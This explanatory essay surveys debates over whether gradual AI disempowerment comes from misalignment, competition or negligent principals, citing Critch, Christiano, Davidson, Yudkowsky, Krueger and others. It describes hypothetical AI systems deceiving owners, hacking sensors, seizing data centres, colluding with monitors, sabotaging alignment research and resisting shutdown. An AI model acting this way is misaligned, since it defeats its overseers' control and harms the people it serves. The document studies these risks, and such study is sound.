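One of the paper's several short answers compares people to monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of the monkeys have loyal human representatives, but other people in the city care only about growth and security. The representatives earn less because they spend time on the monkeys' interests, and they gradually become a small and weak group. Companies bid for the forest and governments tax it until even the monkeys with investments have to sell, and then the rent ruins them. The story explains how loyal representatives could lose, but it assumes that the city is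 already full of humans who do not work for any monkey. The equivalent for people is an economy already full of AI systems that do not work for any person, and a critic would want to know who built those systems and let them keep what they earned.

The same author described a government that uses a slightly superhuman AI system. Some officials want the system to put world peace first and others want it to put the country first, so its instructions are a confused mixture that factions compete to rewrite. The system never arranges cooperation with other countries and ends up promoting the growth of one part of the power structure, while everyone else is permanently pushed aside. The scenario is easy to imagine because governments already make policy in a similar way. It leaves open whether anyone in that part of the power structure still gives the orders.

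Another answer was a model with two groups, in which only the stronger group survives the week. One group tells its AI to gain as much power as possible. The other tells its AI to do the same but keep humans in charge. The first group wins, and its humans are no longer in control. A critic asked why only one group could survive, and why keeping humans in charge would put the second group at such a disadvantage. The model shows that such a disadvantage could matter, but whether it does depends on how large it is.

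The most detailed story comes from Davidson, who tried to build the strongest version of a view he doubted. In his scenario, about twenty companies in several rival regions develop advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt it for customers. The systems are misaligned. They do not try to seize power, but they use most of the resources they manage for their own ends. People deploy them anyway, because anyone who refuses falls behind, and then adopt beliefs that justify doing so. Some say that AI deserves to inherit the world, and others that nobody should worry about events twenty years away. Companies stop offering systems that tell the truth about what is happening, because few customers want to hear it. Eventually the systems keep more than 99 per cent of the resources for themselves and give their owners a tiny benefit.

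Davidson also explains why the leaders in this story fail to stop it. There are hundreds of them, and they don't expect to die, so their selfish reasons to act are weak. To trust an agreement, each country would have to inspect the other's AI, but neither will let a foreign system examine its data and code, because that system might pass on what it learned. He finds it harder to believe that the process could go on until everyone died, because people would then have much stronger reasons to act together.

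That story depends on misaligned AI, so Davidson tried another in which the companies know how to make their systems truthful and loyal but choose not to sell such systems. Customers prefer flattery, governments prefer advice that supports their plans, and the companies come to believe that their products are honest. A minority who want the truth may still find a way to get it, but they own less than 1 per cent of the world's wealth and can't persuade anyone else. Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected, but he still thought that employees would want honest systems for their own use, and that systems which had to be truthful wherever people could check them might be truthful elsewhere. He guessed that all humans losing power after alignment had been solved was about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

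His second story is the closest anyone in this exchange came to the kind of story the commenter wanted. It is disputable as a counterexample to the possibility claim, because companies that could sell honest systems but choose to sell flattering ones are arguably negligent. The systems in the story are also less than fully loyal to the people who rely on them. Kulveit maintains that the convincing versions need neither misalignment nor a small group in control, if "aligned" means roughly that a system does what its developer wants and approves of. He concedes that they would fail if "aligned" meant doing what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection.

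## The case that these stories describe misaligned AI

Some alignment researchers think Critch and Kulveit describe ordinary misaligned AI and blame competition for what it does. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, made this objection soon after Critch published the production web story. She said the management assistants and automated companies in it do not serve the goals of their own users and owners. If she is right, the catastrophe has the same cause as one involving a single misaligned system, and a method that made each system serve its users and owners would have prevented it.

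Critch asked how she could tell that the systems were misaligned. If she inferred it from the ending, she was assuming the point in dispute, because he thinks loyal systems can together bring about that ending. He asked for one decision in the story that showed a particular system to be badly misaligned with its user, and offered to explain how a loyal system could have made the same decision.

### Christiano's test

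Christiano agreed with Kosoy and asked Critch where an aligned company would use its resources against its shareholders' interests, and what its AI chief executive would decide at that moment. Christiano accepted that competition would make an aligned company automate, trade and invest as efficiently as any other. But the pressure to produce doesn't determine who gets the proceeds. A company could reinvest nearly all its earnings for decades and still hand over its wealth when the shareholders wanted it. Anyone who blames competition for the catastrophe therefore has to explain why the shareholders stop getting anything.

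The early steps of the production web pass this test. A loyal system would recommend automation if rivals were automating, and trade with the fastest companies. It might also switch to digital currencies, but it would keep accounts that its own board could read, even if government auditors could not follow the payments.

The first doubtful step comes when the boards are worried and can't tell whether the companies are serving people or appeasing them. Christiano asked why a loyal chief executive wouldn't discuss the situation openly with the board.

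Critch replied that the system does hold such meetings at first, but they slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without them. The system warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Critch called such a system highly but not perfectly aligned, since he treats alignment as a matter of degree.

Christiano considers it a central example of misalignment. Someone who takes your belongings and will return them only if you check every day is not on your side. Neither is a system that does good things only when its owner can check, while it understands that its other actions will lead to the owner's death. His answer is convincing because the board has only accepted more mistakes in return for speed. It has not told the system to keep the profits or to stay silent about a fatal danger, and a system that can negotiate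 thousands of contracts has time to write a warning. Critch's account would work better if the system could not see the danger either. Christiano allowed for that possibility, but said it was hard to assess without knowing how the danger would stay hidden.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, the factories are too well defended by the time people want to shut the companies down. A loyal company would let its own board in. The companies then no longer need to please people, and less and less of what they do benefits humanity. A loyal company would not change in this way, because its purpose is to serve its shareholders. Christiano asked how that purpose could disappear if every machine in the company shared it.

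Finally, the oxygen and drinking water run out while the machines still get electricity and new buildings. Christiano thinks loyal systems would put the same effort into securing what their owners need. Companies whose robots can build almost anything could presumably build sealed houses with their own air supply. Everyone would die only if no company could afford to protect even its own directors.

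So the production web, as Critch wrote it, fails the test at several points in its second half. The test works less well on a catastrophe made of many small harms. In a game with a thousand firms, each firm can cut oversight exactly as its shareholders would choose given what the other firms are doing, so no single decision is disloyal. But that game doesn't let a firm spend its gains on protecting its owners. If firms could, the most likely result would be a ruined world in which the owners survived, rather than extinction.

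Another commenter pointed out that companies already aim to raise their share price, which does not always benefit shareholders. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the town where its shareholders live, or by ruining a rival whose shares they also own. A system loyal to the company's goal could harm the company's owners. This is a gap in the test, but it doesn't show that the systems in Critch's story are aligned. Christiano noted that Critch's companies do not even deliver profits to their shareholders in the form of real resources.

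Critch later suggested how disloyal companies might grow out of loyal ones. The parts of each company that are best at making deals become more influential, and because competition selects them for speed and simplicity, they care less about people than the company as a whole once did. Each part does what its company wants if that company is considered alone, but together the parts take over. Christiano asked why these parts would cooperate across company lines better than the companies themselves. An American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with a Chinese one would lose money, and competitors would drive it out of business. Critch answered that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But loyal systems could make the same agreement, so it gives disloyal ones no advantage.

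### The same events with misaligned machines

Shortly after Critch's story appeared, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which has many of the same events but also explains what the machines are trying to do.

AI systems begin to run factories, manage investments and design weapons. Soon people can't judge a factory design or an investment by examining it, so they judge by results, such as the money in their accounts. Some early results are false. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, which looks profitable until the client tries to withdraw. A factory colludes with its auditors to report earnings it never made. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as messages from the city say that all is well.

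People correct these failures by looking further ahead and checking more carefully. They penalise a system if anyone later discovers fraud, audit the auditors and install many more cameras. The systems learn to avoid anything that will ever look bad, and for a long time that is nearly as good as avoiding harm. People get beautiful new homes and excellent products, but they are frightened because they no longer understand the economy or their own army. They could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its AI systems can produce good forecasts showing this.

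The checks gradually stop working. People train some AI watchdogs to look for danger, and these always report it, whether or not it is real, while others always offer reassurance. By then machines have built most of the sensors and maintain the surveillance that is supposed to reveal a hidden army. In the end the systems corrupt the sensors, seize the data centres and fill their records with good news for ever, so all the indicators are perfect. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, and people end up dead or powerless.

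When Critch asked which machines were misaligned, Christiano said all of them were. He counts a system as misaligned if it takes actions that it can easily tell its operators would not want. The adviser knows that its client will be angry about the Ponzi scheme. A loyal watchdog would explain how the sensors might fail and which policies would prevent it. People use cameras to see what is actually happening, so a machine that hacks them to show a reassuring picture is working against its operators. In Christiano's account, no machine in the story is trying to help people but failing because of what the other machines do.

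He didn't offer the story as his main forecast. In it, alignment is somewhat harder than he expected, society is more competent, and the outcome is worse. He guessed it was around the 10th to 20th percentile on each. He also thought it unlikely that all the systems would keep trying to look good to people, as they had been trained to do. Systems that had picked up some other goal might deceive people much earlier.

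The story is still a useful comparison because governments and companies in it try many of the remedies a structural account would suggest, such as signing treaties, regulating drones and making owners responsible for the harm their machines do. These remedies work for a while and then fail because people have to use misaligned systems to enforce them. Better institutions in Critch's world would have the same weakness if the AI systems there were equally untrustworthy.

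Competition still matters in Christiano's story, since it is why no country will stop alone. He says that advance agreements or a competent world government could have prevented the ending, but he claims that loyal machines would have prevented it too. He thinks intent alignment would be enough to avoid the production web, though he also believes that AI creates or worsens many other threats to human survival. Shulman agrees that it would be enough to avoid the production web, partly because governments would have truthful advisers. He estimates that reasonably effective methods for keeping a system from lying to or murdering its owner would eliminate "a supermajority of the risk".

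### Corrigible AI as an extension of its user

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, similarly says that gradual disempowerment is exactly the sort of problem that corrigibility would solve. A corrigible system accepts correction from people, but Wentworth uses the word in a stronger sense, for an AI system that works as an extension of its user and has no separate purposes. He compares it to a pair of prosthetic legs, whose wearer is walking rather than depending on other people to carry them in a sedan chair.

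This answers one of Kulveit's main worries. People lose some control each time they hand a decision to an AI system that acts as an independent agent, but if the systems are more like extra brainpower, people can delegate nearly everything and still be the ones deciding. Officials who merely approved what an AI proposed would not have corrigible AI in Wentworth's sense.

It is less clear that corrigibility would help people who want different things, since they may just use corrigible AI to compete faster. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that even fully aligned personal AI representatives might not solve important collective action problems in people's favour. He was not certain, and thought it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together. Wentworth's argument is therefore stronger where people lose control to their own AI than where they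 lose it to each other. Wentworth also acknowledges that corrigibility is still a concept and far from a technical plan.

### The view that misalignment would kill people first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, proposed corrigibility as a research goal in 2014. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, doubts that anyone will achieve it in time. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that an AI system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. MIRI tried and failed to find a consistent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown itself. Yudkowsky compares the task to training a system that has learned arithmetic to make one exception and answer that 222 plus 222 is 555. The system might give that answer in training, but he expects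 the exception to break when the system meets very different problems.

The alternative is a system that pursues exactly what humanity would want after reflection, so nobody needs to correct it. Yudkowsky thinks this is even less achievable on a first attempt.

He also considers a world with many superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than any person. He expects that twenty of them with different goals would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out, because people could not reason reliably about the systems' code and so could not join their agreements. For the same reason, he thinks people could not stay safe by having one system watch another. Suppose one AI designs microscopic machines and a second checks the designs, but the designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples and the checker secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the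 universe to any checker that let its designs through. If the checker could verify the commitment, it would approve a design that killed everyone.

This is nearly the reverse of Critch's story, in which companies ruin the world because they can't reach an agreement. Yudkowsky's superintelligences reach one easily. If he is right about how well they would bargain, competition between them is not the main danger. But Yudkowsky's argument is about systems with their own goals. If some of the twenty faithfully represented people, human survival could be part of the agreement. The argument therefore gives little reason to think that loyal systems would be either dangerous or safe together.

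Nate Soares, also of MIRI, applied this pessimism to political solutions in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He wrote an imaginary conversation in which Critch proposes that the leading AI teams agree not to race. Soares supports attempts to form such an alliance but thinks the chance passed in about 2015. Even if the teams agreed, they would have to find a way to end the danger before somebody outside the alliance built a deadly system, and the cost of building one falls every year. An alliance would give researchers more time but leave the technical problem unsolved.

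MIRI remains pessimistic about corrigibility. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, describes it as an especially difficult goal to train into an AI system, and more difficult the smarter the system gets. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, told Robert Wiblin about a plan to make corrigibility an AI system's only goal. Earlier proposals combined it with a useful goal such as curing cancer, which gives the system reasons to resist correction. Harms still called the plan "extremely dangerous" and said that it would be much wiser to slow down research on AI capabilities. He knew of effectively nobody working on corrigibility full-time.

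Yudkowsky and Soares also put misalignment first, but their argument differs from Kosoy and Christiano's. Kosoy and Christiano say that Critch has misdescribed the cause of the catastrophe in his own story. A detailed story in which loyal systems let their owners starve would count against them, but not against Yudkowsky and Soares, who don't expect anyone to have loyal superintelligent systems in time for that to happen. Their forecast would look doubtful if people lived for many years alongside very capable, imperfectly aligned AI that never tried to take over.

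The forecast therefore doesn't support the sufficiency claim, because one can believe both that misaligned AI will kill everyone within a few years and that loyal AI would have ruined the world more slowly. The forecast doesn't clearly support the priority claim either. Soares says that good enough global coordination would be a way to win, although he thinks the world is nowhere near it. If alignment is too hard to solve in time, an agreement to slow down may help more than another alignment researcher.

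Misalignment and competition may also overlap. A review of Kulveit's paper divided the future into a phase of solving alignment and a later phase of keeping control. One reader objected that the pressures of the second phase already affect the first. People who build AI for their country's sake feel they have to work as fast as possible, which leaves less time to make it safe.

### AI that is misaligned but does not seek power

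In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson says that the gradual account is most distinctive when AI is persistently somewhat misaligned but does not seek power. Such a system might do well at everything its users can check and neglect what they can't. He thinks people would stay in control if AI were much better aligned, and that if it were much worse it would try to seize power, which is the familiar takeover risk.

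He doubts that the intermediate state would last, because people would ask millions of superintelligent systems to work on alignment. These systems would think more than a hundred times as fast as humans and would have years to work while people slowly lost influence. If they were aligned well enough to make some progress, their successors would be better aligned and would make more. If they made no progress, they might be sabotaging the research and pretending to be loyal, which would again be AI seeking power.

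Davidson also considers systems that neither help nor sabotage. They aim to score well on each task, so they produce alignment research that looks good, but they don't work together to hide its faults. He thinks people would probably notice the faults, and that their attempts to fix the problem might produce either truly aligned AI or power-seeking AI. Either outcome would end the intermediate state.

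This argument depends on people being able to tell good alignment research from bad. In Christiano's story, the watchdogs do not conspire, at least at first, but their reports gradually become worthless because people can't tell real warnings from false ones. Research on aligning superintelligent systems might be as hard to judge. Davidson himself suggests that alignment might become harder as AI becomes more intelligent and its work more complicated, so that millions of good researchers would not be enough. He adds that the share of effort that goes into alignment could shrink as people lost interest in hearing about the problem. He concludes that the intermediate state might persist after all.

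### When competition keeps a solution out of use

Krueger, who also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that Davidson had set too low a bar for counting a story as misalignment. He said that today's systems are already misaligned and people are racing to build more of them. His main worry is that safe systems will perform much worse than unsafe ones. People could then know how to solve alignment and still have misaligned AI, because competition would keep them from using the solution.

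Suppose that a reliable method makes a management system loyal but halves the number of contracts it can negotiate in a day. Every company knows the method, and every board would like to use it. But a company that used it alone would lose its customers, so they all buy the faster, disloyal system. The real sacrifice may be much smaller than in this example, and Christiano expects preserving human values to require very little sacrifice if alignment itself turns out to be easy.

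Davidson accepted the basic mechanism, which he said he would call competitive pressure to hand over control to misaligned AI. He was unsure how much harm would follow if the AI never sought power, and he found it hard to see why people could never cooperate to take control back from systems that were not trying to keep it.

Krueger's objection doesn't refute the possibility claim, because every system in such a catastrophe is misaligned. But misalignment would be only the last step before the harm, and competition would be the reason for it. The objection does refute the sufficiency claim, unless "solving alignment" means that everyone uses aligned systems. If it means that researchers have found a method that works, the companies in the example have solved alignment and the catastrophe happens anyway. The priority claim could still be true, since research might make the method cheap enough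 for every company to adopt. But a rule that forced all of them to adopt it at once would have the same effect.

Kosoy raised this difficulty in 2021, in the same comment as her diagnosis. She noted that aligned AI might have to compete with unaligned AI already in use, so making AI safe must not make it less capable. She suspected that some loss of capability was unavoidable, and that aligned systems would therefore need a significant head start over all unaligned ones. Researchers could provide it by solving alignment early enough. Otherwise, someone would have to hold back the companies that were ready to release their systems first.

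## The case that these stories describe negligent, selfish or poorly served human principals

A company that releases a disloyal system because its rivals are doing so has made a decision that may or may not be reasonable. Some critics therefore trace structural catastrophes to the people in charge rather than to the machines. Their agents may be serving them poorly, or they may be careless or gaining from a change that ruins everyone else.

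### Agents that keep too much for themselves

Christiano described poorly served principals in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is good at reaching goals that are easy to measure. A system can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob work out whether he should. With such systems, a police force can lower reported crime by suppressing complaints, and advisers can increase an investor's wealth on paper while the investor's real control over resources shrinks. People correct the measures for a while, but eventually they need machines to make the corrections too.

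Christiano also warns that some systems may come to seek influence for its own sake. Training would not remove these systems, because performing well in training is a good way to gain influence. They might behave well until a war or natural disaster left people unable to recover from a widespread failure of automated systems.

Both parts of the story assume that people have failed to solve intent alignment. But Christiano remarks that the early losses would look much like corporate lobbying or the principal-agent problems of human institutions, and the economist Robin Hanson took up that comparison in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). Anyone who hires an agent has to cover the agent's costs, and the agent can earn an extra amount, called an agency rent, when the principal and rival agents cannot see everything it knows and does. Hanson finds it plausible that people who get twice as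 much value from their agents also lose about twice as much to them in rents. In Christiano's story, as Hanson reads it, the losses grow so much faster than the gains that people end up worse off than before. Hanson knew of no support for this in the large economic literature on agency. Economists have found that agents cause more trouble when their actions are hidden, when results are noisy, and when they are hard to replace or can easily coordinate, but have not found that smarter agents do. Most of their models already assume perfectly rational agents, and Hanson says the rents in them are typically "limited and modest", though he gives no figures.

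A small example shows where a rent comes from. An owner hires a manager for a project worth 1,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds 80 per cent of the time if the manager works hard and 40 per cent otherwise. Hard work costs the manager 20. An owner who could watch the manager would pay 20 for the work and keep 780 on average. An owner who sees only the result has to offer a bonus for success. Hard work raises the chance of earning the bonus by 40 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 50 to cover the manager's cost of 20. With a bonus of 50, the manager earns 40 on average for work that costs 20. The extra 20 is the rent, and the owner keeps 760 on average.

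The rent grows when results are a weaker sign of effort. If the project would succeed 60 per cent of the time without hard work, the bonus has to be 100 and the rent is 60. The rent also depends on the manager having nothing to lose. If the owner could fine the manager 20 for each failure, a bonus of 30 would be enough, and the manager would earn 20 on average.

A cleverer manager would not earn more, because this one already makes the choice that pays best. The owner's loss is also limited, because if the bonus cost more than the hard work was worth, the owner would stop offering it and accept a lower rate of success. Both results depend on the manager having only two choices, to work hard or not, so the model excludes a manager who forges the accounts or locks the owner out of the building.

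### Why the economic models transfer poorly

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined Hanson's argument in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). After a long search and conversations with several economists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Small changes to a principal-agent model's assumptions can also change its result, so a modest rent in one setting is weak evidence about the rent in another.

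Most models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. Carlier and Davidson asked the economist Daniel Garrett about a principal who rewards cuts in carbon dioxide without realising that one way to achieve them would kill everyone. Garrett replied that such a principal "could end up providing incentives to kill everyone", and suggested that economists pay little attention to cases like this because the conclusion is so immediate. If so, the lack of catastrophes in the models is little evidence of how likely they are. One commenter replied that real employers are often unaware of what their agents might do, so economists would have had good reason to include this in their models if leaving it out had made them fail. That is a fair defence of the models as accounts of ordinary firms, but economists have had no reason to explain the behaviour of agents far more capable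 than any employer, because no such agents have existed.

Hanson had imagined a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing advisers, and doubted that the child would be worse off with smarter ones. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, answered with real cases in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019). Richard III was the official protector of the young Edward V of England, and deposed and probably killed him. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, reigned for 36 days before his main administrator deposed him. Armstrong argued that economists mostly study agents in places where institutions punish serious betrayal, and that people can't count on institutions to punish powerful AI. A commenter pointed out that he picked his examples because they ended badly. Nobody in the exchange compared how often advisers depose children with how often they depose adults,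 which would be necessary to find out whether a large gap in ability makes betrayal more likely.

Carlier and Davidson expect that people would soon stop using AI systems if they could not enforce agreements with them. That may be true early on, but Christiano said in his 2021 AXRP interview that once people had delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they would have no other way to get it done, and the employees could stop them from going back. The owner in the example above can always withdraw the bonus, and without that option the loss would not have this limit.

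Christiano also told Carlier and Davidson that his story does not need unusually large rents. Ordinary rents could make AI systems rich as a group while people grew richer too, just as the rise of China has made Americans better off in absolute terms. The main loss would come later, if AI systems and people fought or competed for scarce resources. Agency theory covers how much an agent can keep, but not what it does with the money afterwards. Carlier and Davidson compare this to an employee who saves her wages, buys a gun and shoots her employer.

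The size of the rents still matters, because an AI system that earns none has no savings to use in a conflict. Carlier and Davidson expect rents to rise as tasks become more complex and harder to monitor, and to fall as AI systems compete, since copying a system is much easier than training another human expert. They first wrote that agents would "inevitably" earn some rent, but withdrew the word after another researcher, Wei Dai, pointed to a standard model with hidden effort and no rent. Hanson and Christiano agree that without rents, most of the wealth AI produces could go to the people who own the AI.

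### AI systems as principals and agents

More recently, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) applied the theory to groups of AI systems in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. They consider a supervising model that divides a task among other models. Each of these has material that the supervisor lacks, and the supervisor could not check all of it without losing much of the benefit of delegating. They say that scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, combines two problems that economists already know. A system that secretly works against its principal is like an employee who slacks off when nobody is looking, and one that behaves well until people trust it is like a used-car seller who knows the car is defective. They recommend that researchers try remedies from economics, such as audits, reputation scores and better incentives, but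 they have not tested whether these work on AI.

In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) doubts that incentives would work well on AI agents. Pay motivates people because they want money, and he points out that AI systems may not want it. Designers could make a system care about its own resources, but this would create the conflict of interest that incentives are meant to solve. Kolt adds that AI agents often do harm because they lack competence at a task, which a bonus would not fix.

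Even if agency theory fits AI well, it explains only how agents take advantage of principals, not why a principal who knows the danger would delegate anyway. In a footnote, Carlier and Davidson suggest that during a war, or under strong competition, a government or firm could benefit from delegating to an AI system that might cause a catastrophe, even though humanity would be worse off. They call this an externality, a harm that falls on outsiders, and say it belongs to public economics rather than agency theory. The boards in Critch's story are in this position once they begin to worry. They know their systems may be dangerous but keep using them, so a critic could call them negligent.

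### Accident, misuse and negligence

Krueger thinks the usual vocabulary hides negligence. In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, he objects that "accident" makes a catastrophe sound unpredictable when the risk was obvious and people did not take it seriously enough, while "misuse" suggests a villain. In his view, neither good intentions nor failing to foresee exactly how a system would go wrong excuses developers.

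Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, answered that "accident" often does imply blame when people talk about a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, and they blame Boeing. To Shah, "structural" sounds much more like a claim that no particular person or company was at fault. Krueger called this a good point, but he worried that people who thought of the risk as a matter of accidents would conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

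Shah is right about how people use the word, but Krueger worries about what they would do next. Airlines and regulators could ground the 737 MAX while Boeing fixed it, but if one AI company withdraws its system, its customers may switch to a rival's.

In the same discussion, Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, described a war between two countries in which each side's generals tell their AI systems to help them win, and together the systems kill everyone. Byrnes would not call this an accident, because both systems did what the generals asked, and he would not necessarily call either side's conduct misuse. The generals may still have been negligent, depending on what else they could have done.

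### A test for negligence

American courts have a well-known test for negligence, which Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose. Under this test, people have a duty to take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

By this test, the boards in the ten-firm game are negligent, because each gains 3 by cutting its oversight and does 10 of damage in total. Most of that damage falls on other firms, but the test counts harm to everyone. A board would still be negligent if there were a thousand firms and each did only a thousandth of the harm, because the damage from its own cut would still be much larger than its gain.

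A race is different if one firm dropping out would barely reduce the expected harm. Suppose four firms are racing to release dangerous systems. Holding back would cost each firm 10, and the expected harm is 100 if they all race. If only one firm holds back, the others release systems nearly as dangerous, and the expected harm falls only to 95. That firm would give up 10 to prevent 5, so the test does not require it to hold back. But if all four held back, they would give up 40 to prevent 100, so the test does require restraint from the four together.

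The answer for one firm depends on what its rivals do. In the table, a firm that races alone can still do most of the harm.

| Rivals that hold back | Expected harm if the firm races | Expected harm if it holds back | Harm prevented | Is racing negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 95 | 5 | No |
| 1 | 95 | 90 | 5 | No |
| 2 | 90 | 75 | 15 | Yes |
| 3 | 75 | 0 | 75 | Yes |

A firm is not negligent for racing if every other firm is racing too, but it is negligent if it starts racing while all the others hold back. Two firms that held back at their own expense would oblige the third to do the same, and then the fourth.

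This is a better counterexample to the possibility claim than the ten-firm game, where the boards put their own profits ahead of a larger loss to others. A board in the first row of the table could care about every stranger as much as about its shareholders and still decide to race.

### Who is at fault in the race

The test also applies to precautions other than holding back, so the firms may still be negligent. A firm could offer to stop if the others did. Suppose that making the offer costs 1 and raises the chance that all four stop by 5 percentage points. The expected harm falls by 5, while the expected cost is 3, made up of 1 for the offer and 2 for the 5 per cent chance that the four firms together have to spend 40. A firm that didn't make the offer would be negligent, even though it was right to keep racing until the others agreed. A firm that lobbied against a common rule would be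 more clearly at fault.

A firm can be negligent even if everyone else in its industry behaves the same way. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand found tugboats unseaworthy because they had no working radios to receive storm warnings, although most tugs at the time did not carry them. But a radio helps a tug regardless of what other tugs carry, whereas one AI firm's restraint may help hardly anyone while its rivals race.

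The excuse is also easy to abuse. Each firm estimates for itself how much good its restraint would do, and a firm that profits from racing has a reason to guess low. If only a few laboratories are near the front, one that dropped out might slow the others considerably by giving them less reason to hurry. In the discussion of Krueger's post, Rob Bensinger of MIRI predicted that a researcher who heard about "recklessness risk" would not feel reckless at work and so would feel "off the hook". Asking what the work is likely to cause would be a better check than asking whether it feels reckless.

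A regulator with authority over all four firms could prevent 100 of harm for 40 plus the cost of enforcement. If it knew these figures and did nothing, it would be negligent even if none of the firms were. But if each firm is in a different country, each national regulator controls only one firm and faces the same table as that firm. The governments would then be at fault if they did not try to reach a treaty. If they tried sincerely and failed, and the firms had also made their offers, no one would be at fault by this test. If the AI systems had also obeyed their owners, the catastrophe would have happened without a misaligned system or a culpable principal.

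A defender of the possibility claim could reply that the four firms were negligent as a group, and in a sense they were, since together they did not spend 40 to prevent 100. But they had no way to decide as a group, and nobody can identify a firm that should have acted differently. Blaming the group in this way is very close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant by calling a risk structural.

How often real races resemble the first row of the table depends on whether one firm's restraint changes what the others do and whether an offer to stop together has a real chance of success. If either is true, a critic can usually find someone to blame.

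### A few people left in control

Some of the people in charge may not want to stop, because the change benefits them. Davidson says in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the most convincing stories of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or leave a few humans in control. If the AI systems are loyal, the leaders of the main states and AI companies can use them to protect their own position. Davidson suggests that, at worst, these leaders could shelter in a bunker while their AI systems competed on their behalf, then take control of the proceeds.

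The dilemma does not cover stories in which everyone loses power despite loyal AI. Davidson guessed that these are about ten times less likely than either alternative, but he did so in rough notes written after a couple of days on the subject, and no model supports the figure. Krueger objected that Davidson had set too high a bar, because a risk can be worth studying even if it is less likely than the largest ones. Davidson then edited his post to qualify the point.

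The dilemma helps defenders of reduction by making it harder to find a plausible case in which loyal AI leaves every human without power. But solving alignment would not prevent a few people from ruling everyone else, which is also a catastrophe on most views. Anyone who accepts the dilemma therefore has to give up the sufficiency claim for that outcome.

Krueger described a case in which selfish leaders eventually lose power themselves. A leader might accept a deal to be rich and powerful for the next hundred years, after which an AI system takes over and does as it pleases. Each leader who accepts makes it harder for the others to refuse, because the others need power now to have any later. Davidson thought the story must involve misaligned AI, since otherwise the leader could hand over to a system that shared the leader's aims. Krueger disagreed, because the leaders would be making a real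 trade-off between the short term and the long term. If he is right, the story counts against the sufficiency claim but not against the possibility claim, because leaders who give up their successors' future for their own benefit are culpable.

### Concentration that nobody sought

Power can also become concentrated without anyone trying to seize it. Davidson distinguishes a coup from a situation in which owners and officials let competition and cultural change take their course and everyone else loses influence. Laws can contribute to this unintentionally. In the discussion of Davidson's post, a reply on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI in 2025, and suggested that this was mostly an unintended result of consumer protection laws and rules that discourage companies from selling shares to the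 public. Another participant concluded that such restrictions would concentrate economic power in the people allowed to invest.

It would be odd to call this misuse, which means harm that a person causes on purpose. Someone whose shares rise while other people lose their wages has not used AI against anyone and may not know what is happening. The lawmakers were trying to protect small investors. At this stage, nobody is guilty of anything worse than a lack of foresight.

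But a concentration of power is a catastrophe only if it lasts, and by then the people who benefit will have noticed it. If they use automated police to stop a protest, or surveillance to keep an opposition party from winning an election, they are plainly misusing AI, even if they gained their power innocently. Most people would call them selfish if they only voted against a tax that would share the wealth, but few would say they had misused AI.

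Wealthy owners could not use the four firms' defence, because an owner who gives away half a fortune helps the people who receive it, whatever other owners do. The defence works better for governments. A government that gave up its automated army might only leave its citizens defenceless against a neighbour that kept its own, so each government could have a good reason to hold on to power that none of them set out to gain.

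## The case that structure and misalignment are joint causes

People can blame the First World War on the statesmen who ordered their armies to mobilise in 1914, or on the conditions in which they gave those orders, such as the rigid railway timetables. Both explanations can be true, since more patient leaders might have waited despite the timetables, and the actual leaders might have kept negotiating if the timetables had been more flexible. Some writers think the dispute over structural risk comes partly from mistakenly treating two causes of one catastrophe as rival explanations.

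Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted structural explanations to complement the study of misuse and accidents, not replace it. In a 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Dafoe said that structural risk is "not an exclusive category". He places it upstream of accidents and misuse because social conditions can make both more likely.

Dafoe's example in the interview was the Cuban Missile Crisis. The nuclear weapons had no design flaw, and the American and Soviet leaders were legitimate and acted for their countries, but their rivalry led them to risk a nuclear war. He considers this neither misuse nor a technical accident. A critic could still call the leaders reckless, and Dafoe counts criminal negligence as a kind of misuse. If the leaders took risks that responsible people would have refused, both the rivalry and their recklessness caused the crisis.

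### Structure as a perspective

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone describe structure mainly as a perspective from which anyone can examine any risk, by asking which incentives led people, even competent and well-meaning ones, to do something harmful. If so, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural, because all of it can be examined this way. Krueger's claim that the large majority is structural is of the kind they reject. They suggest asking how important structural causes are to a particular risk, or how much changing the incentives would reduce that risk, compared with other measures.

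Every machine in Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* is misaligned, but Clarke and Whittlestone include the story among their examples of risks with structural causes because people hand over control to those machines to stay competitive.

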